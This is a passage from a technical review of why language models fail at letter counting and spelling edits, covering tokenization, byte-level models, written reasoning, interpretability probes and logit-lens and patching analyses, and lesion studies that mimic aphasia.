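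One of their control experiments gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. This still made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so correct spelling can't fully explain the method's general benefit. They didn't report the control model's counting results, which would have been the most useful comparison.

Another way to supply letters is to force the tokenizer to split words into single characters. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) tried two versions of this with Llama 3.3 70B. One split English text into bytes. The other replaced each English letter with a character from the Amharic script, which is so rare in training data that tokenizers usually break each character into bytes.

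| Task | Ordinary English | English split into bytes | English in Amharic characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 13.5% | 20.9% | 98.6% |
| Swap two letters | 12.7% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
| Delete a letter | 67.5% | 78.8% | 98.9% |
| Insert a word | 96.6% | 1.4% | 97.1% |
| Delete a word | 96.5% | 3.7% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 75.2% | 39.4% | 98.0% |

Splitting English into bytes helped Llama slightly with editing letters but ruined its performance on the word tasks. English in this form was rare in Llama's training data. Its answers contained random capitals and extra spaces, and were sometimes little more than repeated 1s. The unfamiliar format probably also caused some of its remaining letter errors. Uzan and Pinter avoided forced splitting for this reason, and note that studies using it have reached conflicting conclusions about tokenization.

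The Amharic version worked almost perfectly, but it both separated the letters and made the words unrecognisable. Edman and colleagues think the second change was important because models are biased towards writing real words, which interferes when the right answer is something like "thebreb". Separating the letters also didn't help every model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 41.9% on actual Amharic text, where the tokenizer also separates characters, compared with 62.1% on English.

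### Models that read bytes

Separate letters are normal input for a model trained on bytes from the start, and such a model still learns to recognise words. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one on bytes and the other on ordinary tokens, using about the same amount of text for both. They then fine-tuned both models on tasks like those in CUTE. The table shows results for the largest pair.

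| Operation | Token model, letters in real words | Token model, letters in random strings | Token model, words in sentences | Byte model, letters in real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 31.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Delete | 41.1% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Substitute | 32.0% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Swap | 18.0% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 100% |

The token model could carry out all four operations. It failed mainly when applying them to letters inside a real word, where several letters usually share one token. A random string such as "bdj" rarely matches a long token, so the tokenizer usually splits it into shorter ones.

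The bias towards real words could also explain why random strings were easier. But the byte model had learned the same language and edited real words almost perfectly, so familiar words are not an obstacle in themselves. This comparison between the byte and token models is the best support here for the tokenization account, although the byte model also used more computation and had extra embeddings for short sequences of bytes. Those advantages seem unlikely to explain an 82-point gap in swapping letters, because the same token model swapped words correctly 98.8% of the time.

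Other byte models have done much worse. The Byte Latent Transformer, which groups bytes into larger units for most of its processing, averaged 54.1% on CUTE. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compares another byte model with a token model and finds little difference between them on several letter tasks. The byte model got 7.8% of letter insertions right and the token model 9.6%. Both were also poor at inserting words, so they may have had trouble with insertion itself.

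Training on letter tasks explains some of the variation. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting Olmo 3, a token model, into a byte model. The original scored 56.9% on CUTE. Further training that included some letter tasks raised this to 72.9% with the tokens unchanged, and the byte version reached 78.6% with the same amount of training. So about 16 of the 22 points came from training and 6 from bytes. *Bolmo* also reports that its byte models did not pick up the knowledge CUTE tests in a short training run unless the data included letter tasks.

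Architecture also matters. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 12-layer models that all read bytes but processed them differently, then fine-tuned them on 500 examples of each letter or word task.

| Model | CUTE score |
|---|---|
| All 12 layers work on every byte | 94.0% |
| Ten middle layers work on one position per word | 0.0% |
| The same, but attention in those layers works on every byte | 64.0% |
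| The same, but only the MLPs in those layers work on every byte | 1.4% |
| Ordinary token model | 35.5% |

A model can therefore receive every letter and still fail completely. In these small models, most of the benefit came from attention that could move information between individual letters. Larger models needed less of this attention. A 24-layer model trained on four times as much text reached 91.6%, with its 18 middle layers working on one position per word. But when letter tasks made up only 1% of the extra training data, it scored 26.4%, below the token model (33.1%) and far below a model that worked on every byte throughout (55.8%).

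These results suggest that tokenization causes spelling failures mainly by putting all of a token's letters at one position, where attention can't pick them out individually, and less by removing information about the letters. This would also help explain why the spelling bee embeddings improved counting only modestly, since they provide the letters but don't give them separate positions.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

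Spelling a word out before answering also gives a model separate letters. *SubTokenTest* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which this helped models edit words. The most useful recent figures come from an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, rather than from the strongest commercial systems. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B into a byte model by deleting all multi-byte tokens from its vocabulary and training it further. They tested both versions with written reasoning on and off.

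| Task | Tokens, no reasoning | Bytes, no reasoning | Tokens, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE average | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Insert a letter (English) | 21.2% | 44.2% | 85% | 95% |
| Count characters (Chinese) | 12.0% | 36.5% | 93% | 100% |
| Reverse text (Chinese) | 6.0% | 25.5% | 59% | 93% |

Without reasoning, a capable model from 2026 still failed at nearly four out of five letter insertions. Reasoning removed most of these failures and reduced the advantage of using bytes from 8.8 points to less than 2 on the CUTE average. This fits the prediction that supplying the letters would fix the failure.

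However, the byte version improved almost as much, even though it already had the letters. With reasoning, its accuracy at inserting letters rose by 51 points, compared with 64 for the token version. Reasoning must therefore do more than reveal letters. It probably also lets a model work through them one at a time and keep a running result in its own text.

The Chinese counting results also suggest that tokenization is not the only cause of counting errors. About 64% of Qwen's tokens for Chinese text are single characters, so tokenization hides much less than it does in English, yet the token version counted correctly only 12% of the time without reasoning. Models also made errors when counting whole words in a list, which is further evidence that counting is difficult even when no spelling is involved.

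If anything, the averages with reasoning are too low. On the task of deleting a word from a sentence, the token version's accuracy fell from 97% to 64%, mainly because 36 of its 100 answers ran past the length limit.

Commercial systems still make these mistakes in some modes. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode kept saying that "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling it aloud correctly. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question on to a stronger one. A single viral video can't show how common the error is, and this one isn't a clean test of counting because the model had already said "three" and may have been repeating that answer.

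### An input limit or a separable mechanism

Warrington and Shallice checked KF's hearing because, if he had misheard the digits, his errors would not have been evidence of a damaged memory store. Most failures to edit letters in language models look like a similar problem with the input. The token model trained by Wang and colleagues could insert, delete and swap pieces when it received them separately, so we need not suppose that it lacked a special mechanism for editing letters.

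Llama's results in *EXECUTE* show the risk of inferring mechanisms from such failures. On ordinary English, it was 67.5% accurate at deleting letters and 96.5% accurate at deleting words. On English split into bytes, it was 78.8% accurate at deleting letters and 3.7% accurate at deleting words. This is a full crossover, even though the same weights produced both sets of scores. A researcher who saw only the scores and thought they came from two different models might have inferred separate mechanisms for letters and words.

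The predictions held up better for editing than for counting. Giving models separate letters largely fixed editing if they had some practice with such input, and most of the byte models that failed either merged letters early or had little of that practice. Counting errors barely depended on how the tokenizer split the word, and many persisted with separate letters until the model could reason in writing. A wrong answer about "strawberry" can therefore have at least two causes, poor access to the letters and difficulty keeping a tally in a single step. Difficulty keeping a tally also affects counting characters and whole words, so it is not evidence of a mechanism specific to spelling.

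These tests can't rule out that a model uses different components to delete a letter and to delete a word, because it could still do both well whenever it gets the right input. To find out, a researcher would have to disrupt one ability and see whether the other still works.

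## Looking inside a model that miscounts letters

Varying a model's input can narrow down why it miscounts letters. With an open-weight model, researchers can also check whether its activations contain the letters, or even the right count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Ayan Datta and four colleagues, is the most detailed attempt, and it examines the near-random answers described earlier. They gave each model 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and took the most probable next token as the model's answer. Instruction-tuned versions were right only about 40% of the time and mostly answered "1" or "2".

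Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from the wrong answers that these models can't count letters. The conclusion depends on three techniques (probes, the logit lens and activation patching), each of which can mislead in a different way.

### Finding the letters

A model can't count letters unless it has some information about them. Acharya and colleagues summarise two earlier studies, both from 2022, that found this information in token embeddings. Kaushal and Mahowald found that the embeddings encode much of a token's spelling, and that those of larger models encode more of it. Itzhak and Levy found that the embeddings of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were enough to spell up to a third of each model's vocabulary.

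Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied how four models with about 7 billion parameters spell out tokens. They used only words and word fragments of at least five letters that are each a single token, so that tokenization did not reveal any of the spelling. After three examples, each model had to write a token with spaces between its letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B only 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters but was still above 70% at the fifth.

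They then trained probes to read each letter from the embedding alone. Linear probes failed, so they used small neural networks. In the three models with large vocabularies, the networks identified the first letter more than 80% of the time and did steadily worse on later ones. In Amber, the networks did much worse even on the first letter.

Probes on the later layers, which Hiraoka and Inui applied to the model's state just before it wrote each letter, did better. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy jumped just before the middle of the network, and in the last layers of most models it was almost perfect for every letter. In three of the four models, the jump came at the layer that attended most strongly to the token being spelled, so the models probably retrieve the letters from that token as they write.

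The near-perfect accuracy of probes in the last layers mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give, since a model about to write "k" must have a final state that favours "k". The letters already written can also raise accuracy, because "t o" makes "k" easier to guess. Still, these results help explain why a model can spell a word that it can't edit. When it spells, it has a separate step for each letter, which it doesn't have when it answers a counting question with one token.

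### Reading the count with a probe

A linear probe for counting turns an activation $\mathbf h$ into one score for each possible count:

$$\mathbf z = W\mathbf h,\qquad \text{predicted count}=\arg\max_c z_c.$$

The model's weights stay fixed, and training changes only $W$. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter at each layer. For each letter, they collected 1,000 words containing it zero times, 1,000 containing it once, and so on until they ran out of words. They tested each probe only on words that were not in its training data.

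They took activations from three places. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual tokens were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the model has to combine several tokens, accuracy stayed above 80%. At the last token of the prompt, it was consistently below 80%. Only this last position directly produces the answer, so some of the information seems to fade before reaching it. The probes could read the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

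The model's answers, by contrast, are right a third of the time, but the probe has an easier task. A probe for "r" only has to count r's, and it is trained on thousands of labelled words. The model has to identify from the prompt which letter to count, and it gets no labelled examples.

### Controls for probes

A probe can also do well by memorising labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have no pattern, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

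Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks, arguing that memorised labels wouldn't help the probe with test words it had never seen. Acharya and colleagues criticise this omission and don't rely on the argument, though they ran no random-label control either. They also kept training and test words separate, and compared each probe with the word-only floor described earlier.

The floor matters more here than a control task would. The argument about new words answers the worry about memorisation well, but a probe can also learn a shortcut that works on new words, such as word length. A random-label control wouldn't detect this, because length doesn't help predict random labels. In the first counting set that Acharya and colleagues built, the word-only predictors were right 67.6% of the time, more than twice as often as a predictor that always gives the most common answer. Datta and colleagues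 also balanced their words by count but describe no matching for length, so some of their 80% may come from such shortcuts.

On the other hand, the floor is strict, because one of its predictors encodes which letters of the alphabet the word contains, and that is already much of the spelling. A probe that fails to beat this floor might still be reading a real count, but there would be no way to tell.

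After Acharya and colleagues removed the shortcuts they had found, the floor was 40.4%, and the best probe across the 16 models scored 25.9 points above it. They also compared each probe with the model's own answers, which it gave after seeing three worked examples. The probes scored about 10 points higher on average, both in the three smallest models and in the three largest. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models differ and a single probe had to handle every letter. But a 10-point lead is much weaker support for the idea that a model "knows" the count and can't express it.

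An error in the researchers' code can look like a selective failure in the model. In an early version of this work, Gemma-2-9B seemed to name the first letter of a word correctly only 9.8% of the time. The true figure was 100%. The code had been reading the wrong position because Gemma's tokenizer adds padding on the left.

### What the model stores and what the question adds

Suppose a probe at the end of "The last letter of the word 'cat' is" detects a t. The model may have worked out the last letter because the prompt called for it, or it may represent that letter whenever it processes "cat". To test which, Acharya and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on the word's own tokens in the sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', which doesn't call for any letter. The models process text from left to right, so the only text before "cat" that they can use is "The word" and a quotation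 mark.

In all 16 models, probes on these tokens scored above the floor for the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding, ranging from just over half for the first letter to 73% for the last and 82% for the most frequent.

This seems to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's work, in which linear probes on embeddings failed. Part of the explanation may be that Acharya and colleagues used different words for training and testing, but allowed those words to share tokens. If a tokenizer ends both "walking" and "sleeping" with the token "ing", a probe trained on the first word can learn that this token ends in g and get the second word right. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which could inflate the figure for the last letter in particular. Hiraoka and Inui used single-token items, so their probes couldn't do this.

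Asking the question added a second signal at the end of the prompt, in the later half of the network, and this signal was stronger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter was 25.7 points above the floor at the end of the prompt and 30.7 points above it at the word. In the much larger phi-4, it was 43.4 points above the floor at the end of the prompt and 34.4 at the word. Averaged over the models, about 70% of the question's effect on this probe depended on asking for the last letter, while asking something else about the word's characters contributed 8%.

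The counting results don't show that larger models count letters better internally. The question's effect on the counting probe didn't reliably grow with model size. The probe also kept about half of its lead over the floor when the prompt only mentioned the word and the letter, as in 'The word "cat" and the letter "a" appear in this sentence.' Much of the signal the probe decodes as a count is therefore present even when the prompt doesn't ask for a count.

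### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples, and it may find a pattern that the model never uses. The logit lens avoids the training by applying the model's own output step too early. It takes the state at some layer $i$, normalises it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts states to logits:

$$L_i(t) = \left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf h_i)\right)[t].$$

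The result is roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues converted these logits to probabilities and tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer the model finally gives}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

through the layers, over about 100 prompts that each model got wrong. They describe a rise in this gap as suppression of the correct answer. The rise came mostly at the end. The final layer raised the probability of Qwen2.5-3B's usual answer by about 30%, and of LLaMA-3.2-3B's by about 7%. In Qwen, they attributed 4% of suppression to the second-last MLP, 9% to the final attention heads and 8% to the final MLP. In LLaMA, nearly all of it came from the final MLP.

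Choosing only wrong answers makes a late rise almost inevitable. If the model's final answer is wrong, it must be more probable than the correct one by the last layer, so the gap between them ends above zero. The gap also starts near zero, because in most early layers the lens gives almost no probability to any digit. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that in five models the lens first predicted a digit between 75% and 88% of the way through the model.

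The gap between the wrong and right answers can grow even while the right answer's probability rises. Suppose the right answer is "2", and a layer raises its probability from 8% to 25% while raising that of "1" from 10% to 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 25, though the layer has roughly tripled the probability of the right answer. A fall in the right answer's logit relative to those of the other counts would be better evidence of suppression. Running the lens on prompts that the model gets right would also help, since late layers may do much the same there.

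### Activation patching

Activation patching can establish that a component affects the answer, which the lens and probes can't do because they don't change anything in the model. Datta and colleagues paired a clean prompt, such as one asking for the number of a's in "apple", with a corrupted prompt that has a different answer, such as one asking for the number of a's in "ada". They saved the activations from the clean run and inserted them, one at a time, into the corrupted run.

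Their measure of success starts from the logit difference,

$$\Delta = L(\text{correct}) - \tfrac12\left(L(\text{wrong}_1)+L(\text{wrong}_2)\right),$$

where the two wrong answers are the most probable ones, usually the other two of "1", "2" and "3". Here "correct" always means correct for the clean prompt, even during the corrupted run. Write $\Delta_+$ for its value in the clean run, $\Delta_-$ for its value in the corrupted run, and $\Delta_*$ for its value in the corrupted run after patching. The restoration score is then

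$$R=\frac{\Delta_*-\Delta_-}{\Delta_+-\Delta_-}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the activation restores half the difference. A negative score means the activation pushes the model away from the clean prompt's answer.

No attention layer stood out as the route from the word to the answer. Restoration was below 5% and scattered over many layers, and the researchers could not interpret the attention patterns of the heads with larger individual effects. One head in Qwen2.5-3B scored around −10% to −15%, which they took as support for late suppression. They place this head in the final layer, but it is labeled layer 32, and Venkatesh gives the model 36 layers.

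The patching and lens results also come from different sets of prompts. Datta and colleagues patched only pairs in which $\Delta$ was positive for the clean prompt, so the model already leaned towards the right answer. Since the model answers "1" to nearly everything, the right answer to many of those clean prompts was probably 1. A positive $\Delta$ also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For example, if the logits are 4 for the right count and 5 and 1 for the wrong ones, $\Delta$ is 1 but the model still answers wrongly.

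Their averages also give extra weight to extreme scores. They combined the scores $s_i$ from different positions and prompts as

$$\frac{\sum_i |s_i|\,s_i}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

The ordinary mean of nine scores of 0.02 and one of −0.3 is −0.012, but this formula gives −0.18. A component that is usually harmless but occasionally disruptive can therefore look like a strong suppressor.

Even clear suppression wouldn't explain the failure by itself, because some attention heads also lower the correct answer's logit when models complete sentences with the right name, a task they do well. To show that the late components cause the miscounts, a researcher would have to disable them and check whether the model then counts correctly, which Datta and colleagues didn't do.

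### Disabling the layer that writes the wrong answer

Venkatesh looked inside models with a related failure, miscounting how often a word appears in a list, such as "apple" repeated ten times. Every word was a single token, so the task required no information about letters. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "8" and Llama-3.2-3B answered "14", while two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

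In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens showed "12" going into the MLP at layer 14 and "8" coming out. Venkatesh describes this as the MLP overwriting a correct count, because a probe could read the number of words almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding. But the lens showed the same "12" for every list of 8 to 15 words, so at least in the lens, the MLP replaced one fixed answer with another. When Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero, the model never recovered a right answer. It still answered "8" for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and "16" for lists of 12 and 15.

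The larger Llama model fits the theory better. Replacing the output of its MLP at layer 26 with an average from other lists changed its answers.

| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

These answers are all within one of the right number, so this MLP does seem to hide a roughly correct count. Separating the words with commas fixed the count of ten apples without any intervention, which also suggests the model has a usable mechanism that the original format doesn't trigger.

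The probe is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Venkatesh fitted it to 13 prompts that differed only in how many times the word was repeated. Each repetition also made the prompt one token longer, so a probe based only on prompt length would have scored perfectly. Lists of a fixed total length, with some other words mixed in, would separate the number of repetitions from the prompt length.

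### Whether the output step can use the count

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, locates the problem after all the layers, where the model converts its final state to logits. The unembedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token, and the logit for "3" is

$$L(3)=\mathbf w_3\cdot\mathbf h=|\mathbf w_3|\,|\mathbf h|\cos\theta.$$

If the model stores the count along a direction orthogonal to $\mathbf w_3$, the count can change without affecting this logit.

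Garcia's main task was counting animals or objects in a passage. In Qwen3-8B, the directions that probes used to read the count were almost at right angles to the rows for the digits. The absolute cosine was at most 0.032, compared with about 0.013 for random directions and 0.115 for a probe that read the model's own next token. Another method of finding the direction, based on differences between the average states for each count, gave 0.038, about three times the random value, so the digit rows may be slightly more aligned with the count than the probes suggest.

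Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9 and let the model answer only with a digit. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 49.3% to 98.0%. A probe reached 96.8%.

Choosing among nine retrained rows is the same operation as using a linear probe on the final state, even though it looks like a repair. The 98% therefore confirms that a count, or something closely related to it, is still readable in that state, but it doesn't independently show that the original rows were at fault. Garcia checked probes against shuffled labels for the passages, and they predicted nothing, but this control can't detect a shortcut such as word length in the letter task.

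When the model could write anything, it gave no correct answers for the passages with the retrained rows, because it began with other words and didn't reach a digit within the limit. Retraining part of the attention layers worked better, with 83.1% correct on a mixture of tasks, but only 51.2% on counting letters in a separate test. Some of the original failure may also come from requiring the model to answer immediately with a digit. The unmodified model was right 88.7% of the time on more natural questions about objects, where it had room for a short answer.

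### A wrong answer without lost information

Ait Hou and colleagues group these three studies as evidence that models have the count but fail to output it. But the studies differ on what happens to the count. Late layers could remove it, add a stronger wrong answer, or leave it in a form that the output step doesn't use.

There is also a simpler possibility, for which *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example. Let the right answer $Z$ be either 0 or 1, and let the model's logits be

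$$L(0)=0,\qquad L(1)=Z-2.$$

The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers "0". That logit still determines the right answer, because it is −1 when $Z$ is 1 and −2 when $Z$ is 0. It is just too low, and adding 1.5 to it would correct every answer. A model that always says "1" when counting letters could have the same problem. A probe on its final state would then recover the correct count whenever the model answered wrongly, but this would not show that any information had been lost.

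To test this, a researcher can train one decoder on the final state and another on the logits of the possible answers. If the first does reliably better, the output step has lost information. Acharya and colleagues ran a similar test across all their tasks. They kept only the part of the final state that affects differences between the candidate answers' logits and retrained the probe on it. Its accuracy fell by 1.6 points where the original probe and the model's answers were closest, and by 9.8 points where they were furthest apart. The output step therefore seems to lose some information, but most of what the probe used remained. This makes a bias towards certain answers more plausible than a complete disconnection, at least in these models.

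### How the diagnosis changes

Probes show that models hold a lot of information about spelling before anyone asks for it. This rules out the strict form of the missing-input explanation for letter tasks, which looked good from behaviour alone. The results also fit the weaker form, because later letters are harder to read from the model than the first and the information is spread over several layers. It is still unclear whether a model uses any of this information when it counts letters.

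The probes give some evidence that a model that answers "1" to everything has a mechanism for counting letters, even though its answers suggest otherwise. But the count they read might be a by-product of word length and other features. Finding the components that do the adding would be stronger evidence. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) identifies such components for a different task, in which a model tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. Several attention heads in the model's first layer each contribute part of the count, and their outputs sum to the total. So a language model can add up hidden properties of its tokens. Nobody has yet shown a comparable mechanism for counting the r's in a word, and the patching results for letter counting didn't reveal one.

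Failing to find such a mechanism doesn't prove that none exists. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, internal vectors changed the model's output even though two kinds of lens and a nonlinear probe all failed to read the answer. The usual tools can therefore miss components that affect the answer, and they can also detect information that has no effect on it.

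The internal evidence most supports the idea that the model loses the answer near the output, which a score of 33% could not have suggested by itself. This evidence is strongest for repeated words in Llama-3.2-3B, where changing one late MLP brought the answers close to the right count. For letters, a probe can read a signal of the count, though the signal's size is uncertain, and the late layers favor wrong answers, but we have no experiment that connects the two findings. One such experiment would change the part of the state that a probe reads as "2" so that it reads as "3", leave everything else alone, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

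These studies don't show whether counting letters and counting words depend on separable mechanisms, because they mostly look at one kind of counting at a time. Comparing where the two counts appear inside a model wouldn't show this either. Garcia found that the directions for counts in natural and artificial prompts were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.114), though both kinds of prompt asked the model to count things in a text. If a change of wording can make the directions differ this much, different directions for letters and words would be weak evidence of different mechanisms.

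## Producing selective failures by damaging components

Damaging a model and looking for a double dissociation is the most direct way to find out whether letter counting and word counting have separable mechanisms. Most lesion experiments inspired by neuropsychology concern other abilities. In many of them, researchers try to reproduce aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a stroke or other brain damage, because clinicians have described its varieties in detail.

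### Designing a lesion

Researchers have lesioned whole layers, single attention heads, weight matrices, small groups of neurons and directions within a weight matrix. They can change a component's weights, which affects every token the model processes, or overwrite its activations, which they can do at only certain tokens, such as those in the question.

A lesion can also be partial. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged one weight matrix $W$ at a time by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of a random mask $M$:

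$$\widetilde W = W\odot M,\qquad M_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-s).$$

Each mask entry is 0 with probability $s$ and 1 otherwise, so a severity of $s=0.25$ sets about a quarter of the weights to zero. Testing several severities shows whether an ability declines gradually or collapses, and helps researchers avoid comparing a light lesion with a heavy one.

The replacement value matters too. Let $a$ be a head's output for some input and $\bar a$ its average over ordinary text. Then

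$$a=\bar a+(a-\bar a).$$

Only the second part changes with the input, so only that part can carry information about the input to later layers. Replacing $a$ with zero removes both parts. Suppose one number in the head's output always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to 0 moves it far outside the range that later layers received in training, and the model may fail because those layers can't handle such a value. Setting it to 10 removes the same information but shifts the number by at most 1.

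The mean can also be unrealistic. If the number is always either 0 or 10, its average of 5 never occurs. A third option, which McGrath and colleagues used in their work on self-repair, is to copy the output from a different prompt. This value does occur, but it may carry misleading information from the other prompt.

To check whether their results depended on setting weights to zero, Roll and colleagues instead replaced the weights with the average weight of the matrix. The outputs were fairly similar, but the lesion was almost the same as zeroing, because positive and negative weights nearly cancel and the replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced. When the researchers averaged within each row or column, the differences between attention and MLP lesions were much less similar to the original ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.8). Replacing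 a component's output with its average output would be a better check, because the concern is that zeroing produces unfamiliar activations.

A control lesion removes the same number of components as the targeted lesion, chosen at random. If it does just as much harm, the choice of components made no difference. But lesions of the same size can do different amounts of general damage, so it helps to match them on that too, for example by how much they change the model's next-token predictions.

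Scoring is harder when the model writes freely than when there is one right answer. A scorer that must choose a human syndrome for each output will assign one even to gibberish.

### Seven matrices in five small models

Roll and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, on five models with about 1 billion parameters each from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They damaged seven matrices in every layer at four severities and collected 112,426 outputs. The 20 prompts included requests to describe a happy childhood memory, repeat the word "catastrophe" and say whether people cut grass with an axe. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test of aphasia.

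Four of the matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the MLP, also known as the feed-forward network.

Damage to the two kinds of component was about equally harmful overall. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after feed-forward lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions. To compare the kinds of symptom, Roll and colleagues calculated the distance between the two average profiles,

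$$\delta=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21}(f_k-a_k)^2},$$

where $f_k$ and $a_k$ are the percentages of outputs with symptom $k$ after feed-forward and attention lesions. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66. It rose to 8.05 points when the lesion removed the whole matrix.

Feed-forward lesions led to more outputs with unclear meaning than attention lesions did, and this symptom accounts for over half of the squared distance. They also tended to produce more stock phrases and drifting off topic. Roll and colleagues describe attention lesions as relatively more harmful to fluency and phonology (sound errors, which in text means malformed words). The evidence for this is weak, because false starts, a fluency symptom, were reliably more common after feed-forward lesions, and each phonological symptom appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs.

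A distance of 3.73 points is about the same as the typical change from one severity to the next. It is an average over hundreds of lesions, and a single lesion's profile is little help in identifying which component was damaged. A classifier trained on some of the models and tested on another distinguished attention from feed-forward lesions with only 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a smaller test on Gemma, profiles for the key matrix and an MLP matrix were 17.3 points apart on average, but profiles for two lesions of the same matrix, made with different random masks, were 13.5 points apart.

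Roll and colleagues also noticed that query and key lesions resembled each other, as did value and output lesions. At full severity, the design of the models guarantees this. If every query or every key is zero, a head attends equally to all the tokens it can see. If the value or output matrix is zero, attention adds nothing. The MLP's output for a state $h$ is

$$m=W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\right),\qquad \sigma(0)=0,$$

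so zeroing any one of its three matrices makes the whole output zero. Seven complete lesions of a layer therefore amount to only three different ones. The contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions survives this objection, but the finer groupings are informative only when the lesions are partial.

#### Depth and size

The effects also varied with depth. Models left out function words and word endings most often after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems with meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked about 60% of the way through, and lesions after about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that models determine meaning and grammar early so that later layers can handle the wording. However, they rescaled each symptom before comparing depths, so the peak for a rare symptom may reflect very few outputs.

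In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging one layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damaging pairs of components did little. Damaging several layers at once brought symptoms back. When a quarter of the gate weights in those layers were removed, 41% of outputs contained repetition loops, compared with 2% when the key matrices were damaged instead. Single layers may still contribute in larger models, since self-repair could hide their contribution and a checklist of obvious language problems could miss subtler harm.

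#### Comparison with people

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | Human speech | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

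The combinations of symptoms also differed. In a set of texts labelled by clinicians, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model samples.

Much of what the checklist counts as a symptom in these models is unrelated to the lesions. Repetition loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic had an average rate of 33.4% in lesioned models and 32.3% in intact ones on prompts that asked for connected text. The models always chose the most probable next token, which often makes small models repeat themselves. The comparison between attention and feed-forward lesions is more reliable, because both kinds of lesion start from the same intact models, and subtracting the intact scores left a similar difference.

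### Claims of human-like aphasia

Other researchers, who mainly try to reproduce two types of aphasia, report a closer match with patients. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort in short, ungrammatical phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If one lesion produced the first pattern and another produced the second, that would suggest that grammar and meaning depend on different parts of a model.

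In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) damaged parts of a Chinese model that can describe pictures. They used two measures of text similarity to compare its descriptions of a standard clinical drawing with those of 51 people with aphasia. Damaging single layers or heads produced text slightly closer to the Wernicke group's than to any other group's. On the measure that compares meanings, average similarity was 0.63 for Wernicke's aphasia, 0.60 for Broca's and 0.57 for global aphasia, a severe form that affects all of language.

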